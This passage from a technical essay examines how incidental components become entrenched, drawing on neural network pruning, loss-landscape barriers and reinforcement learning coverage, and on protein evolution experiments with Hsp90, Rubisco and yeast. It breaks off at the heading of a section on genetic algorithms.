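If the others move by *e*, the loss rises by ½*a* *d*² + *d* *b* *e* + ½*e*ᵀ*D* *e*. This is smallest when *e* = −*D*⁻¹*b*ᵀ*d*, which gives

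readapted cost = ½ (*a* − *b* *D*⁻¹*b*ᵀ) *d*²

The expression in brackets is the Schur complement. The subtracted term is never negative, so readaptation can reduce the harm from a deletion but not increase it.

Suppose two weights both equal 1 at a minimum of the loss, where the Hessian has diagonal entries of 1 and off-diagonal entries of 0.9. Deleting the first weight raises the loss by ½ × 1 = 0.5 if the second stays frozen, but by only ½ × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.095 if the second readapts. The difference is 0.405, so 81% of the first weight's apparent importance came from the second weight's dependence on it, which retraining can undo.

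A coupling of −0.9 gives the same two costs, although the weights then have a different relationship:

| | Coupling +0.9 | Coupling −0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First weight deleted, second frozen | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First weight deleted, second readapts | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Value of the second weight after readapting | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Both weights deleted | 1.9 | 0.1 |

With positive coupling, the two weights have nearly the same effect, so the second can replace the first when it is removed. With negative coupling, the second weight mostly offsets the first and has little use without it, much like a component that has adapted to compensate for a quirk. Deleting both weights distinguishes these cases, which can't be done by deleting only one and measuring the increase in loss with the other frozen and after it readapts.

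Dependence can also be spread thinly across many partners. If a weight has a coupling of 0.3 to each of ten partners that are not coupled to one another, readaptation removes 10 × 0.3² = 90% of the frozen cost. Examining the partners one at a time would suggest that each accounts for only 9%.

### What pruning experiments measured

Engineers encountered both costs when they tried to shrink networks by deleting weights. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990) ranked weights by the frozen cost, ½*hu*², where *u* is a weight's value and *h* its diagonal entry in the Hessian. They assumed that the network was at a minimum, that the loss was nearly quadratic, and that the cost of deleting several weights was the sum of their separate costs. The last assumption ignores every coupling. Under it, the predicted cost of deleting both weights in the table is 1.0, but the true cost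 is 1.9 or 0.1.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. The predicted rise in loss matched the actual rise for roughly the first 800 deletions. After that the two diverged, partly because couplings between parameters mattered more as deletions accumulated. When the researchers retrained the network after deleting parameters, its performance stayed almost the same until they had deleted about 1,500. Much of the damage from the later deletions therefore came from a dependence on those parameters that further training could undo.

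Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, ranked weights by the readapted cost instead. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, gives weight *q* the score

*w*² / (2 [*H*⁻¹]*qq*)

where [*H*⁻¹]*qq* is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian. This equals the Schur-complement cost, because inverting the whole matrix accounts for every coupling at once. In the two-weight example, the entry is 1/0.19, or about 5.26, and the score is again 0.095. The method also calculates how the remaining weights should move, so it can delete a weight and readapt the others in one step.

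Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian for every problem they investigated. By adjusting the remaining weights to compensate for those they removed, they cut networks for three small logical problems from 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4, without retraining or losing accuracy.

They also found deletions that retraining could not repair. A nine-weight network had learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Optimal Brain Damage and a method that removes the smallest weight each deleted a weight, and further gradient descent could not then bring the error to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and reached zero error immediately. The failed retraining does not by itself show lock-in, because the remaining eight weights may have been unable to represent the function at all.

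### Why dependence is not yet lock-in

A readapted cost above zero means that every nearby solution without the component is worse. In the two-weight example, removing the first weight raises the lowest loss the network can reach by 0.095. If the deleted weight is then allowed to change again, training restores it. Judging by the curvature alone, the component is worth having.

If the readapted cost is zero, the network can shrink the component while adjusting its partners, without the loss rising along the way. A small penalty on large weights could then be enough to remove the component, so a readapted cost of zero does not indicate lock-in either.

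Lock-in requires a second solution that training cannot reach, and this calculation cannot detect one. A quadratic surface has no separate second minimum, so the Hessian at one solution gives no information about another. Showing lock-in therefore requires finding the other solution and identifying what prevents training from reaching it, which may be a barrier, a flat region, or a model that no longer samples the alternative.

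### Barriers

A barrier is a rise in loss that occurs on every path to the other solution. Each path has a highest loss, and the barrier's height is the lowest of these values minus the loss at the start.

Gradient descent changes all the weights at once, so it can get past some obstacles that stop a search limited to single changes. In the six-state example from the first section, the easiest route by single changes requires a 0.20 drop in reward. A system that could gradually vary how often it uses the quirk and each partner would need a drop of only 0.125. A search that accepts only improvements would still be blocked by this smaller drop.

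*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example of a true barrier. A network with two hidden neurons can compute "exclusive or", and swapping the two neurons gives a second network that computes the same function. Any continuous path between the two networks misclassifies at least one input along the way. Adding a third neuron removes the barrier, because the spare neuron can take over one neuron's function while that neuron's weights change, and the output layer gives zero weight to whichever neuron is changing.

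A component that is trapped in a small network can therefore be removable in a larger one. Draxler and colleagues also cite earlier work on a network with one hidden layer, which had high barriers with three hidden neurons and lost them as more were added.

### Flat regions

Training can also stall where a downhill path exists. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, proved this for tree tensor networks, simplified models in which each node combines the outputs of the nodes below it. If the network can represent the target exactly, a continuous path leads from any non-optimal weights to a lower loss without ever going uphill. Any local minimum whose weights are the smallest that compute its function is also a global minimum.

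These networks can nevertheless represent functions that gradient descent cannot learn in a reasonable time. One is parity, which is whether an odd number of certain inputs are 1. Partial answers don't help, since knowing 19 of 20 relevant inputs still gives only a 50% chance of guessing correctly. Furman and colleagues showed that a network that has learned half of the problem sits at an extremely flat saddle point, where the slope is zero but some path still leads down. With *n* inputs, even along the best escape route, the loss falls no faster than about the *n*/2-th power of the distance. For 40 inputs, moving a distance of 0.1 would lower the loss by something like 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to detect in any practical training run.

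An older experiment, in *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017), found a similar landscape without the special target. It traced the easiest path between a local minimum and a global one. The path was flat and slightly bumpy for most of its length and dropped sharply only near the global minimum. Along the flat part, the weights rearranged while the network's output hardly changed.

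A load-bearing component could persist in such a region even though no barrier protects it. Longer training might eventually remove it, in which case whether it counts as locked in depends on how much training one allows. Parity is an extreme case, chosen because it is hard to learn, and Furman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary tasks produce saddle points this flat. Their proof about minima also does not cover all networks, and they cite earlier results that some ordinary nonlinear networks have bad local minima.

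### Alternatives that the model no longer samples

Reinforcement learning has its own obstacle, because a model learns only from the attempts it makes. Chance can push it to commit to an inferior action, as the previous section described. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that the best response can nearly disappear even when training removes chance by using the exact slope of the average reward.

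The reason is that a response's score changes in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a model gives an excellent answer worth 1 in 20% of attempts, a good answer worth 0.95 in 70%, and a useless answer worth 0 in 10%. The average reward is 0.865. For a model with one adjustable score per answer, the policy gradient raises each score by the answer's probability times its advantage:

| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Push on its score |
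|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.20 | +0.135 | +0.027 |
| Good | 0.70 | +0.085 | +0.060 |
| Useless | 0.10 | −0.865 | −0.087 |

The good answer gets a larger push than the excellent one because it is more common. After one update with a step size of 1, the average reward rises to 0.876, but the share of excellent answers falls from 20% to 19.8%. In this small case, the share drops to about 18% before it recovers.

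Huang and colleagues constructed a problem in which the fall is much larger. They measured coverage, the expected number of attempts needed to see an optimal response, which is at most 6 at the start. Reward rises throughout training, but coverage worsens to a number that grows exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward. Dividing ε by four doubles the exponent. Training then makes almost no progress for an exponentially long time, even though sampling the original model a few times could have produced an optimal response.

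A penalty for moving away from the original model does not prevent coverage from collapsing. The penalty must be weak to let the model improve enough, and a weak penalty has a significant effect only after the collapse. Huang and colleagues proved that a strong penalty works if training periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, so that each stage makes a small, safe improvement. For a simplified class of models, the number of steps grows only polynomially as the permitted shortfall shrinks. Resetting the reference keeps alternatives available, although it also protects habits already formed.

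In the worst case, the model never samples a success, so training has nothing to reinforce. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a language model with 1.5 billion weights to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. It never succeeded, so every reward was zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, as did two methods that assign credit to intermediate steps and one that encourages varied attempts. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of easier problems, with five branches of five nodes, the same model learned the hard task with the same algorithm. Gradient updates could therefore reach a good solution, and only the lack of successful samples had blocked it.

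The choice of easier problems mattered. When these had only two branches, the model often learned to explore two branches and then answer, and it did the same on the ten-branch problems, where this failed. This illustrates how a habit that earns reward on easy problems can leave a model with no successful attempts on hard ones. It is not a clear case of lock-in, because the habit still earned full reward on half of the training data.

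Two other works describe milder versions of the problem. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) observes that reinforcement learning often makes a model's first answer more accurate but its answers less varied, so taking the best of many attempts helps less. It attributes this to pretrained models already concentrating on a few kinds of answer, and reports that an objective favouring exploration produces more varied solutions. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) derives a similar loss of diversity for basic policy gradients, and finds that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each choice, loses less diversity.

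### The case against barriers in large networks

Barriers may be rare in large networks. At a local minimum, the loss must not fall in any direction, and a large network has millions or billions of directions. For deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, mathematicians have proved that every local minimum is global. Experiments on realistic networks also suggest that barriers are rare.

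Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starts. Halfway along the straight line between two such networks, the classifiers were nearly useless, with test error reaching 90% for one design. But along a path with a single bend, training loss and test error stayed almost constant. To find this path, Garipov and colleagues fixed its two ends, picked random points along it, and repeatedly moved the bend to lower the loss at those points.

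Draxler and colleagues independently found similar paths, using a technique from chemistry that treats the path as a chain of points and moves each point toward lower loss, perpendicular to the path. In one deep network, the training loss was 0.0008 at the ends of the path and 0.0046 at its highest point, compared with 2.3 before training. Barriers were lower in wider networks and especially in deeper ones. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues extended the result from single paths to multidimensional regions of low loss that connect many separately trained networks.

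Draxler and colleagues explain these paths by readaptation. If one weight changes slightly, the many others can adjust to compensate, then another weight can change, and so on. In terms of the Hessian, each step barely increases the loss once the other weights have readapted. If such a path led from a network with an incidental component to an equally good one without it, no barrier would hold the component in place.

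This is a serious objection to any account of lock-in that relies on barriers, but it does not cover every case. The networks at the two ends started from different random initializations, and nobody chose them so that one would contain a particular component and the other would not. A later section describes experiments that compare networks chosen that way. The objection also does not address lock-in through flat regions or lost alternatives.

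### Why training may not follow a path

Training will not necessarily follow a path just because one exists. Garipov and colleagues needed both trained networks to look for the bend in the path between them, and Draxler and colleagues report that finding a path took about as much computation as training the network. Ordinary training has only the network at the start of the path. If the loss is constant along the path, the gradient does not move the network along it, and nothing distinguishes the useful direction from the many other flat ones.

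Training is noisy, so one might expect it to wander along flat paths anyway. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, argue that the noise itself holds networks back. Imagine a valley with a level floor whose walls become steeper further along. Random kicks keep knocking the network part of the way up the walls, and where the walls are steeper, the slope that returns it also pushes it back towards the wider part of the valley. If *g* is the steepness of the walls at position *y* and *T* the strength of the noise, the average drift along the floor is proportional to

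−*T* · (d*g*/d*y*) / *g*

The drift disappears without noise. It grows with larger learning rates and with smaller batches of training examples, since both make the updates noisier.

Di Carlo and colleagues found that in image classifiers, the loss stayed low along the paths between trained networks, but the curvature rose away from both ends. They then trained networks from points partway along a path, returning the weights to the path after every 15 steps. The networks moved back to an end, even when the loss was higher there, and did so faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates.

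Because the networks were forced back onto the path, this tests only how they move along it. Without the correction, they left the path in other directions. The methods for finding paths may also favour ones where the loss is unusually curved, although Di Carlo and colleagues saw similar curvature along straight paths between networks that had shared the early part of training. In those pairs, longer shared training removed the loss barriers sooner than it removed the rise in curvature. These results all come from image classifiers. The drift makes crossing very unlikely rather than impossible.

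The training algorithm also affects which kind of region a network ends up in. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) searched for low-loss paths between 300 pairs of trained networks in each of four sets. It concluded that solutions found by stochastic gradient descent, the noisy version used in practice, lie in smoother and more accessible regions. So a component might be harder to remove after training with one algorithm than with another, even with the same network and data.

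*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes basins, regions of weights within which a model performs almost identically and outside which its abilities collapse. Larger models tolerate larger random changes to their weights. Pretraining creates a basin for basic abilities, and later fine-tuning forms basins for specific ones such as mathematics or coding. The worst directions remain steep at every point, as in the two-weight example with positive coupling, where the curvature is 19 times greater when both weights rise together than when one rises and the other falls. The paper argues that ordinary fine-tuning within a basin should preserve what the model could already do. It could preserve incidental components for the same reason, but a wide basin also leaves room for the network to reorganize so that it no longer needs a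 component.

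## Evidence from evolved proteins

Biologists can study entrenchment by experiment because they can infer the sequence of an ancient protein, make it, and swap amino acids between it and its modern descendant. Such experiments on Hsp90 and Rubisco, two proteins essential to many organisms, show that later changes made the proteins depend on components that earlier versions worked without. Researchers disagree about how often this happens when evolution is neutral, and only some of the findings apply to neural networks.

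### How an added part becomes essential

In 1939 the geneticist Hermann Muller described how a part that begins as an optional addition can become essential. Later changes occur while the part is present, and some of them work only because of it. His is the earliest paper on entrenchment cited in *Historical Contingency and Entrenchment in Protein Evolution Under Purifying Selection* (Shah, McCandlish and Plotkin, 2014).

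*Intelligent Design versus Evolution* credits a simple version of the argument to the biologist H. Allen Orr, who was answering the claim that a system cannot have evolved gradually if removing any one part makes it fail. Suppose an organism relies on part A, which works, but not very well. A mutation adds part B, which helps A but isn't necessary. Another mutation turns A into A*, which works slightly better than A, but only when B is present. Removing B now stops the system, even though B wasn't necessary at first and every step was an improvement.

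In Orr's version, B helps from the start, so it is not an incidental component. But the last step requires only that B be present when A changes. If B had made no difference when it first appeared, A could still have changed into A*, which depends on B. A* doesn't have to be an improvement either, as long as it does no harm while B is present.

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, generalised the idea in the 1980s and called it generative entrenchment. A feature is entrenched to the degree that other features depend on it, as the later stages of an embryo's growth depend on the earlier ones. Changing such a feature disturbs everything that builds on it, so it should evolve slowly even if it has no special merit. *Generative Entrenchment and Evolution*, which he wrote with Jeffrey Schank for a 1986 conference, begins with the long history of attempts to link the study of embryos to the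 study of evolution. Wimsatt later applied the idea to culture, where people build new skills on old ones.

### Epistasis and the order of mutations

Entrenchment requires epistasis, which means that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the protein's sequence. Without it, a mutation that was harmless when it happened would always be harmless to undo.

Shah and colleagues express epistasis in terms of fitness, the rate at which carriers of a sequence leave offspring. Let *f*₀ be the fitness of the original protein, *f*₁ and *f*₂ its fitness with only mutation 1 or only mutation 2, and *f*₁₂ its fitness with both. Then

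*E* = (log *f*₁₂ − log *f*₂) − (log *f*₁ − log *f*₀)

This is the effect of mutation 1 when mutation 2 is present, minus its effect when mutation 2 is absent. Suppose that *f*₀, *f*₁ and *f*₁₂ are all 1 and *f*₂ is 0.95, which makes *E* about 0.05. Undoing mutation 1 would have had no effect on fitness at first, but after mutation 2 it lowers fitness by 5%, so mutation 2 has entrenched mutation 1. The same interaction allowed mutation 2, which would have been harmful without mutation 1, so biologists say that mutation 2 is contingent on mutation 1.

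To measure such effects over real history, biologists need ancient proteins that no longer exist. They infer the sequences of these proteins from living species, using a method called ancestral sequence reconstruction. They line up the same protein from many species and build the family tree that best explains the differences. They then use a model of how often one amino acid replaces another to calculate how probable each of the 20 amino acids is at each position in each ancestor. If every species on both sides of an ancient split has leucine at some position, their common ancestor very probably had it too. The researchers then make a gene for the most probable sequence and put it into a living cell.

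### Fifty substitutions in a simulated protein

A simulation records the whole history, so nothing has to be reconstructed. Shah and colleagues simulated a protein of 238 amino acids from the bacterium *Salmonella* under purifying selection, which removes harmful changes. A program predicted the structure of each mutant and scored its stability. Fitness was highest at the natural protein's stability and decreased above and below it.

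A mutation arises in one individual and then either spreads to the whole population or disappears. In a population of *N*, where the current protein has fitness *f*ₓ and the mutant *f*ᵧ, the chance that the mutant takes over is

(1 − *f*ₓ/*f*ᵧ) / (1 − (*f*ₓ/*f*ᵧ)^*N*)

Shah and colleagues set *N* to 10,000. A mutant of equal fitness then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading through the whole population. One that is 0.01% less fit has about 58% of that chance, and one that is 0.1% less fit has only about 0.05% of it. Slightly harmful mutations can therefore spread, but only if the harm is not much larger than 1/*N*.

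Each of 100 runs lasted for 50 substitutions, which changed about a fifth of the protein. Average fitness fell by about 0.05% over a run, so the substitutions were nearly neutral when they spread. Shah and colleagues then moved single substitutions to earlier points in the history, or undid them at later ones. The substitutions that spread at step 25 would on average have done more harm at any earlier step, and undoing them became more harmful as later substitutions accumulated.

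The published version, *Contingency and entrenchment in protein evolution under purifying selection* (2015), adds that random mutations barely interact in their predicted effects on stability, while those that spread are enriched for such interactions (epistasis). Most mutations do some harm in most versions of a protein, so the ones that survive selection tend to be those that happen to suit the rest of the protein at the time.

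Some of this entrenchment may be easy to undo. Suppose fitness falls with the square of the distance from the best stability. One mutation shifts stability by −1 from its best value, lowering fitness by one (very small) unit, and a later mutation shifts it by +1, restoring fitness. Undoing the first mutation straight away would have raised fitness by one unit. Undoing it after the second leaves stability at +1 and lowers fitness by one unit, although the two mutations interact only through their effects on stability. Undoing both leaves fitness unchanged. In the terms of the previous section, the frozen cost is positive and the readapted cost is zero.

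### Putting old amino acids back into Hsp90

Starr, Flynn and colleagues (2018), in *Pervasive contingency and entrenchment in a billion years of Hsp90 evolution*, measured the same effects in living yeast. Hsp90 (heat shock protein 90) helps other proteins fold, and yeast dies without it. They studied the part of Hsp90 that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies the cell with energy. Using sequences from 261 species, they reconstructed this part's history from an ancestor of animals, fungi and amoebae that lived about a billion years ago to modern baker's yeast. Along this line, 72 of the part's 221 positions changed, some more than once, so the modern protein has lost 98 ancestral amino acids.

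They put each of the 98 back into the modern protein, one at a time, and grew all the resulting yeast together. By sequencing samples at intervals, they could follow how each mutant's numbers changed relative to unmodified yeast. The selection coefficient *s* is the slope of

log(number of mutants / number of unmodified cells)

over time, counted in generations. The median was −0.010, which means that a typical mutant lost about 1% per generation relative to unmodified yeast and would fall to half its relative share in about 69 generations. Two of the reversions were far worse, at −0.38 and −0.54. Starr and colleagues estimate that 93% of the reversions were harmful. Three other statistical methods gave figures from 54% to 95%, a wide range, since effects this small are hard to separate from measurement error.

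A harmful reversion does not by itself prove entrenchment. The newer amino acid might be better in any version of the protein, or it might suit other genes in modern yeast. To distinguish these explanations, Starr and colleagues restored many ancestral amino acids at once by replacing the whole domain with a reconstructed one:

| Ancestral domain | Positions that differ | Fitness predicted from single reversions | Fitness measured |
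|---|---|---|---|
| About 450 million years old | 42 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| About 1 billion years old | 60 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The prediction assumes that the separate losses accumulate. For instance, 42 losses of 1% each would multiply to a fitness of about 0.66. If the modern amino acids were better regardless of context, restoring all 42 old ones should have reduced the yeast's fitness by about a third, but it reduced it by only 1%. A conflict with other genes can't explain the harm either, because those genes were the same modern ones in both experiments, so the old amino acids were harmful only when combined with the newer ones.

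The older domain recovered less, and Starr and colleagues suspected an interacting site elsewhere in Hsp90. They also reverted position 378, which lies outside the domain and helps form the ATP-binding site, and fitness rose from 0.43 to 0.96.

This is stronger evidence than a joint reversal usually provides. In the six-state example from the first section, reversing the quirk and its partner together lowered reward because the partner was useful. In Hsp90, the joint reversal leaves a protein that works almost as well as the modern one, so the experiment also produces the alternative system needed to support a claim of lock-in.

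Starr and colleagues traced the harm from the two worst reversions to changes at specific other positions. Positions 23 and 378 touch in the folded protein, and restoring the ancestral amino acid at 378 relieved the harm from the reversion at 23. Restoring either position 13 or position 151 relieved much of the harm from the reversion at position 7. Neither remedy worked for the other reversion, so the harm came from specific dependencies rather than a general weakness that any stabilising change would have fixed. For 65% of the differences between the oldest ancestor and modern yeast, the ancestral amino acid was better than the modern one in the ancestral protein but worse in the modern protein.

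Starr and colleagues also ran the experiment forwards, putting newer amino acids one at a time into the oldest ancestor. They estimate that 53% were harmful there, with a wide margin of error (27% to 96%). Across both experiments, more than three quarters of the substitutions were contingent on earlier ones, entrenched by later ones, or both. They compare this to a daisy chain, in which each substitution permits the next and is then held in place by it.

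Despite this chain, the protein could still return to its earlier sequence. If every substitution was neutral when it happened, undoing them all in exactly the reverse order would be neutral too. But 42 changes can be undone in about 10⁵¹ different orders, and only that one is guaranteed to be safe. Twelve positions did change back at some point on the way to modern yeast. Most of Hsp90's newer amino acids are therefore entrenched at present, but not necessarily permanently.

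How firmly incidental components are locked in depends partly on population size. Starr and colleagues cut the amount of Hsp90 in the cells to about 1% of normal to magnify small defects. They estimate that a selection coefficient of −0.01 in this assay corresponds to about −0.000005 at normal levels. A mutant with a disadvantage this small would spread almost as easily as a neutral one in a population of 10,000, but would almost never spread in a population of ten million, which is not unusual for microbes.

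### How Rubisco came to need its small subunit

Entrenchment can involve a whole subunit as well as single amino acids. Rubisco is the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide in photosynthesis. In its most complex form, which plants use, eight large subunits carry out the reaction and eight small ones attach to them. Other forms work without small subunits, but this one has needed them for more than 2 billion years. Schulz and colleagues reconstructed large subunits from before and after the small subunit appeared and found that the later ones depended on it in at least three ways.

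One way the enzyme came to depend on the small subunit is through solubility. A single historical substitution makes the older protein clump into insoluble fibres, but it does no harm when the small subunit is attached, because the subunit interferes with the clumping. The substitution does not appear to have improved the enzyme, so better performance does not explain why the dependence arose.

The protein's stability can also come to depend on the small subunit. Schulz and colleagues took a version of the older protein that can bind the small subunit but doesn't need it, and added three historical substitutions near where pairs of large subunits meet. The group of eight large subunits fell apart into pairs and lost about 90% of its activity. Adding the small subunit, which bridges neighbouring pairs, restored nearly all the activity. To check that the separation had caused the loss, they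 added a sugar compound that pushes the pairs back together, and activity returned without the small subunit.

The third is the reaction itself. A substitution at position 192 left the group of eight intact but cut activity by about 60% without the small subunit and by only 13% with it. A further substitution at position 158 removed about 60% of the remaining activity without the small subunit and about 30% with it.

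These layers explain why the later protein was soluble but still dependent on the small subunit after Schulz and colleagues reverted 14 sites chosen to undo the clumping. The reverted protein assembled into groups of eight on its own, but it still had the substitutions that affect the reaction. Reverting positions 158 and 192 as well restored about 25% of the activity. Other substitutions, not yet identified, must account for the rest. One to three changes were enough to create each kind of dependence, but 16 reversions did not remove every dependence.

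Layering also helps explain how the dependence could last so long. A dependence that rests on a single substitution should appear and disappear repeatedly, because one reversion can undo it. But if a protein can have three kinds of dependence that vary independently, and it is free of each a tenth of the time, it is free of all three only a thousandth of the time. Schulz and colleagues mention a cyanobacterium whose Rubisco has become partly soluble without the small subunit but barely works without it.

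It is less clear whether Rubisco would be as good today if it had never acquired the small subunit. Reverting positions 158 and 192 slightly lowered activity when the small subunit was attached, so some of the changes that deepened the dependence may be useful in its presence. But the protein with 14 reversions, also with the small subunit attached, worked at 1.58 reactions per second, compared with 0.29 for the ancestor before the reversions. Evidently, not all of the later changes had made the enzyme faster, though speed in a test tube is only one part of fitness. Schulz and colleagues leave open whether each part that Rubisco recruited allowed it to evolve into better versions, or whether Rubisco drifted into a large region of sequences that work only with the added part and has not evolved back out of it.

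### Yeast that no longer benefits from a lost gene

The partners in Hsp90 and Rubisco accumulated over hundreds of millions of years. Rojas Echenique, Kryazhimskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Modular epistasis and the compensatory evolution of gene deletion mutants*, looked for the same effect within 500 generations. They deleted one gene in each of 37 yeast strains, let 20 populations of each strain evolve, and then tried to restore the deleted gene in 270 of the 740 populations.

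In most of the populations where this worked, the new mutations helped with or without the missing gene, and restoring the gene still helped. The exceptions descended from three strains, which lacked the genes *ADE2*, *HXK2* and *TPS1* respectively. Restoring the gene would have been a large improvement at the start, but after compensation it could stop being one.

The mechanism is clear for *ADE2*, which the researchers included because they expected this result. The gene codes for an enzyme in the chain of reactions that makes adenine, a building block of DNA. Without the enzyme, the substance it processes builds up and poisons the cell. All five populations that Rojas Echenique and colleagues sequenced had broken a gene for an earlier step in the chain, which stopped the poison from forming. After that, restoring *ADE2* alone does not help, and repairing only the earlier gene brings the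 poison back.

This case resembles the six-state example more closely than Hsp90 or Rubisco does, because a better system certainly exists. The strain without *ADE2* began 23% less fit than the reference strain and gained about 17 points, which left it about 6% behind. Getting back to the original requires both repairs. The obstacle looks like a flat stretch in fitness rather than a drop, because restoring *ADE2* first should do little harm and would make the other repair beneficial. A deleted gene also rarely reappears by mutation, however useful it would be. The experimenters made the deletion, and it was harmful from the outset, so the case bears on how a component becomes hard to reverse, not on how an incidental one first spreads.

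Three strains out of 37 may be an undercount, because the researchers could not restore the gene at all in 170 of the 270 populations. The causes may have been technical, such as yeast cells that had doubled their chromosomes. Restoring the gene may also have become lethal, which would be an extreme form of entrenchment.

### Does neutral evolution entrench?

The simulations of Shah and colleagues suggest that entrenchment arises even when nearly every substitution is neutral. Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*, dispute this. They began with an earlier simulation that had found strong entrenchment using a Potts model, which scores a sequence by how well its amino acids fit the patterns in thousands of related proteins:

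φ = − Σ(pairs of sites) *e* − Σ(sites) *h*

Here *h* is a site's preference for its amino acid, and *e* is a pair of sites' preference for their combination of amino acids. Schmelkin and colleagues used the model derived from 26,346 sequences of a family of receptor proteins. These receptors do very different jobs, from detecting light to responding to hormones, so the model can permit a substitution that suits another receptor but would damage the simulated one.

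To find out what is neutral for a particular receptor, Schmelkin and colleagues calculated its φ in up to 100 vertebrate species. The values were close together, ranging from 400 to 416 in absolute value for the receptor MC3R. In the earlier simulation, φ left this range after as few as three substitutions. They then repeated the simulation with a rule that rejected any substitution that moved φ outside the range.

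With this rule, entrenchment almost disappeared. The researchers let each receptor evolve to about the greatest divergence seen among vertebrates, then reverted the changed sites one at a time. On average, about 98% of the reversions stayed within the neutral range. In a receptor called GPR61, where 52 sites had changed on average, a single reversion shifted φ by 1.36 in either direction, and about as many reversions improved the score as worsened it.

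That last result is stronger evidence than the 98%. The neutral range is wide compared with a typical shift, so a reversion could be slightly but consistently harmful and still fall inside it. Most reversions in Hsp90 were harmful, but only slightly, and a test based on this range might have missed them. But entrenchment should make reversions harmful more often than helpful, and in these simulations they were not. The result still depends on how well the Potts model describes real proteins. The model includes interactions between two sites at a time, and Schmelkin and colleagues accept that interactions among three or more could produce more entrenchment. They think strong entrenchment in a real protein may be a sign that its history was not neutral, whether because of adaptation, a change in function or some other form of selection.

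Genomic data suggest the opposite. *Senescence and entrenchment in evolution of amino acid sites* (2020) argues that, over time, epistasis should make the current amino acid at a site fitter relative to the alternatives, while random environmental changes should make it less fit. In vertebrates and insects, it finds strong entrenchment at sites under purifying selection, while at sites under selection for change, the current amino acid becomes relatively less fit over time. However, these proteins evolved in nature, where adaptation elsewhere in a protein could have entrenched sites that were not themselves adapting.

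An experiment on HIV found an entrenchment effect of intermediate size. Haddox, Dingens and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping mutational effects along the evolutionary landscape of HIV envelope*, measured how nearly every possible amino acid change affects the growth of two strains that differ at more than 100 sites in their envelope protein. Exchanging the strains' amino acids at an entrenched site harms both strains, whereas at a site that is not entrenched, a change that harms one strain should help the other. On average the exchanges harmed both strains, but less than a random mutation would, and at many sites they did no harm.

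Haddox and colleagues also compared which amino acids each site tolerates in the two strains. They found a clear difference at only 30 of 659 sites, and 22 of those had the same amino acid in both strains. Entrenchment of substitutions therefore explains only part of the change, a contribution they describe as modest. The two envelope proteins differ at about 11% of sites in the regions that could be compared most reliably, whereas modern Hsp90 differs from its oldest ancestor at 27%, so each old amino acid has more changed sites to conflict with.

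The dispute matters less for neural networks than for biology because reward and loss push training steadily towards improvement. A simulation that permits only neutral changes leaves out the kind of history that Schmelkin and colleagues consider most likely to cause entrenchment. Their result still undermines the general argument that dependence must build up in any system whose parts interact.

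### What carries over to training

Selection acts on each mutation's effect in the current protein, and gradient descent similarly calculates each update with all existing components in place. The filtering that Shah and colleagues found should therefore also occur in networks, although experiments are needed to determine how strong it is there.

Selection also acts on whole organisms, so a neutral gene can spread by hitchhiking, much as one reward for a whole rollout can strengthen a phrase that didn't contribute to it. The protein experiments provide little evidence about this step because they start from amino acids that had already spread. In most cases, nobody knows whether those amino acids spread through chance, hitchhiking or some past advantage.

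Evolution and gradient descent differ most in how they make changes. Proteins usually change one amino acid at a time, and an amino acid can't be partly replaced. Restoring Hsp90's 42 old amino acids together was easy in the laboratory but would be practically impossible as a single step in nature. Gradient descent can weaken a component gradually while the components it interacts with adjust. A large network also has the kind of spare capacity that removed the barrier in Draxler and colleagues' example. So a dependence that would prevent change in a protein of a few hundred amino acids may not prevent it in a network with billions of weights.

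Mutation keeps reintroducing alternatives that selection has discarded. An amino acid that disappeared from a protein a million years ago can return by chance, and selection then acts on it again. But in reinforcement learning, an alternative that the model no longer samples stays lost unless the training method includes some form of exploration.

Mutation also eventually destroys any gene that selection does not maintain. Rubisco's small subunit has survived more than 2 billion years of mutation, which is good evidence that organisms need it. A network's weights do not decay like this unless training penalises large weights, so persistence is much weaker evidence of dependence in a network than in a protein. However, researchers can rerun the history of a network or a digital organism without a given component, which they cannot do for Rubisco and its small subunit.

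## Evidence from genetic algorithms and evolved circuits

Researchers who run evolution in a computer can find out when each component arose, reverse the change that produced it and measure the effect. In the best-known experiments with genetic algorithms, incidental components spread through a population and displaced useful ones, although nothing depended on them. Two other systems did come to depend on incidental components: a population of self-copying programs and a circuit that evolved on a real chip.

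### How a genetic algorithm works

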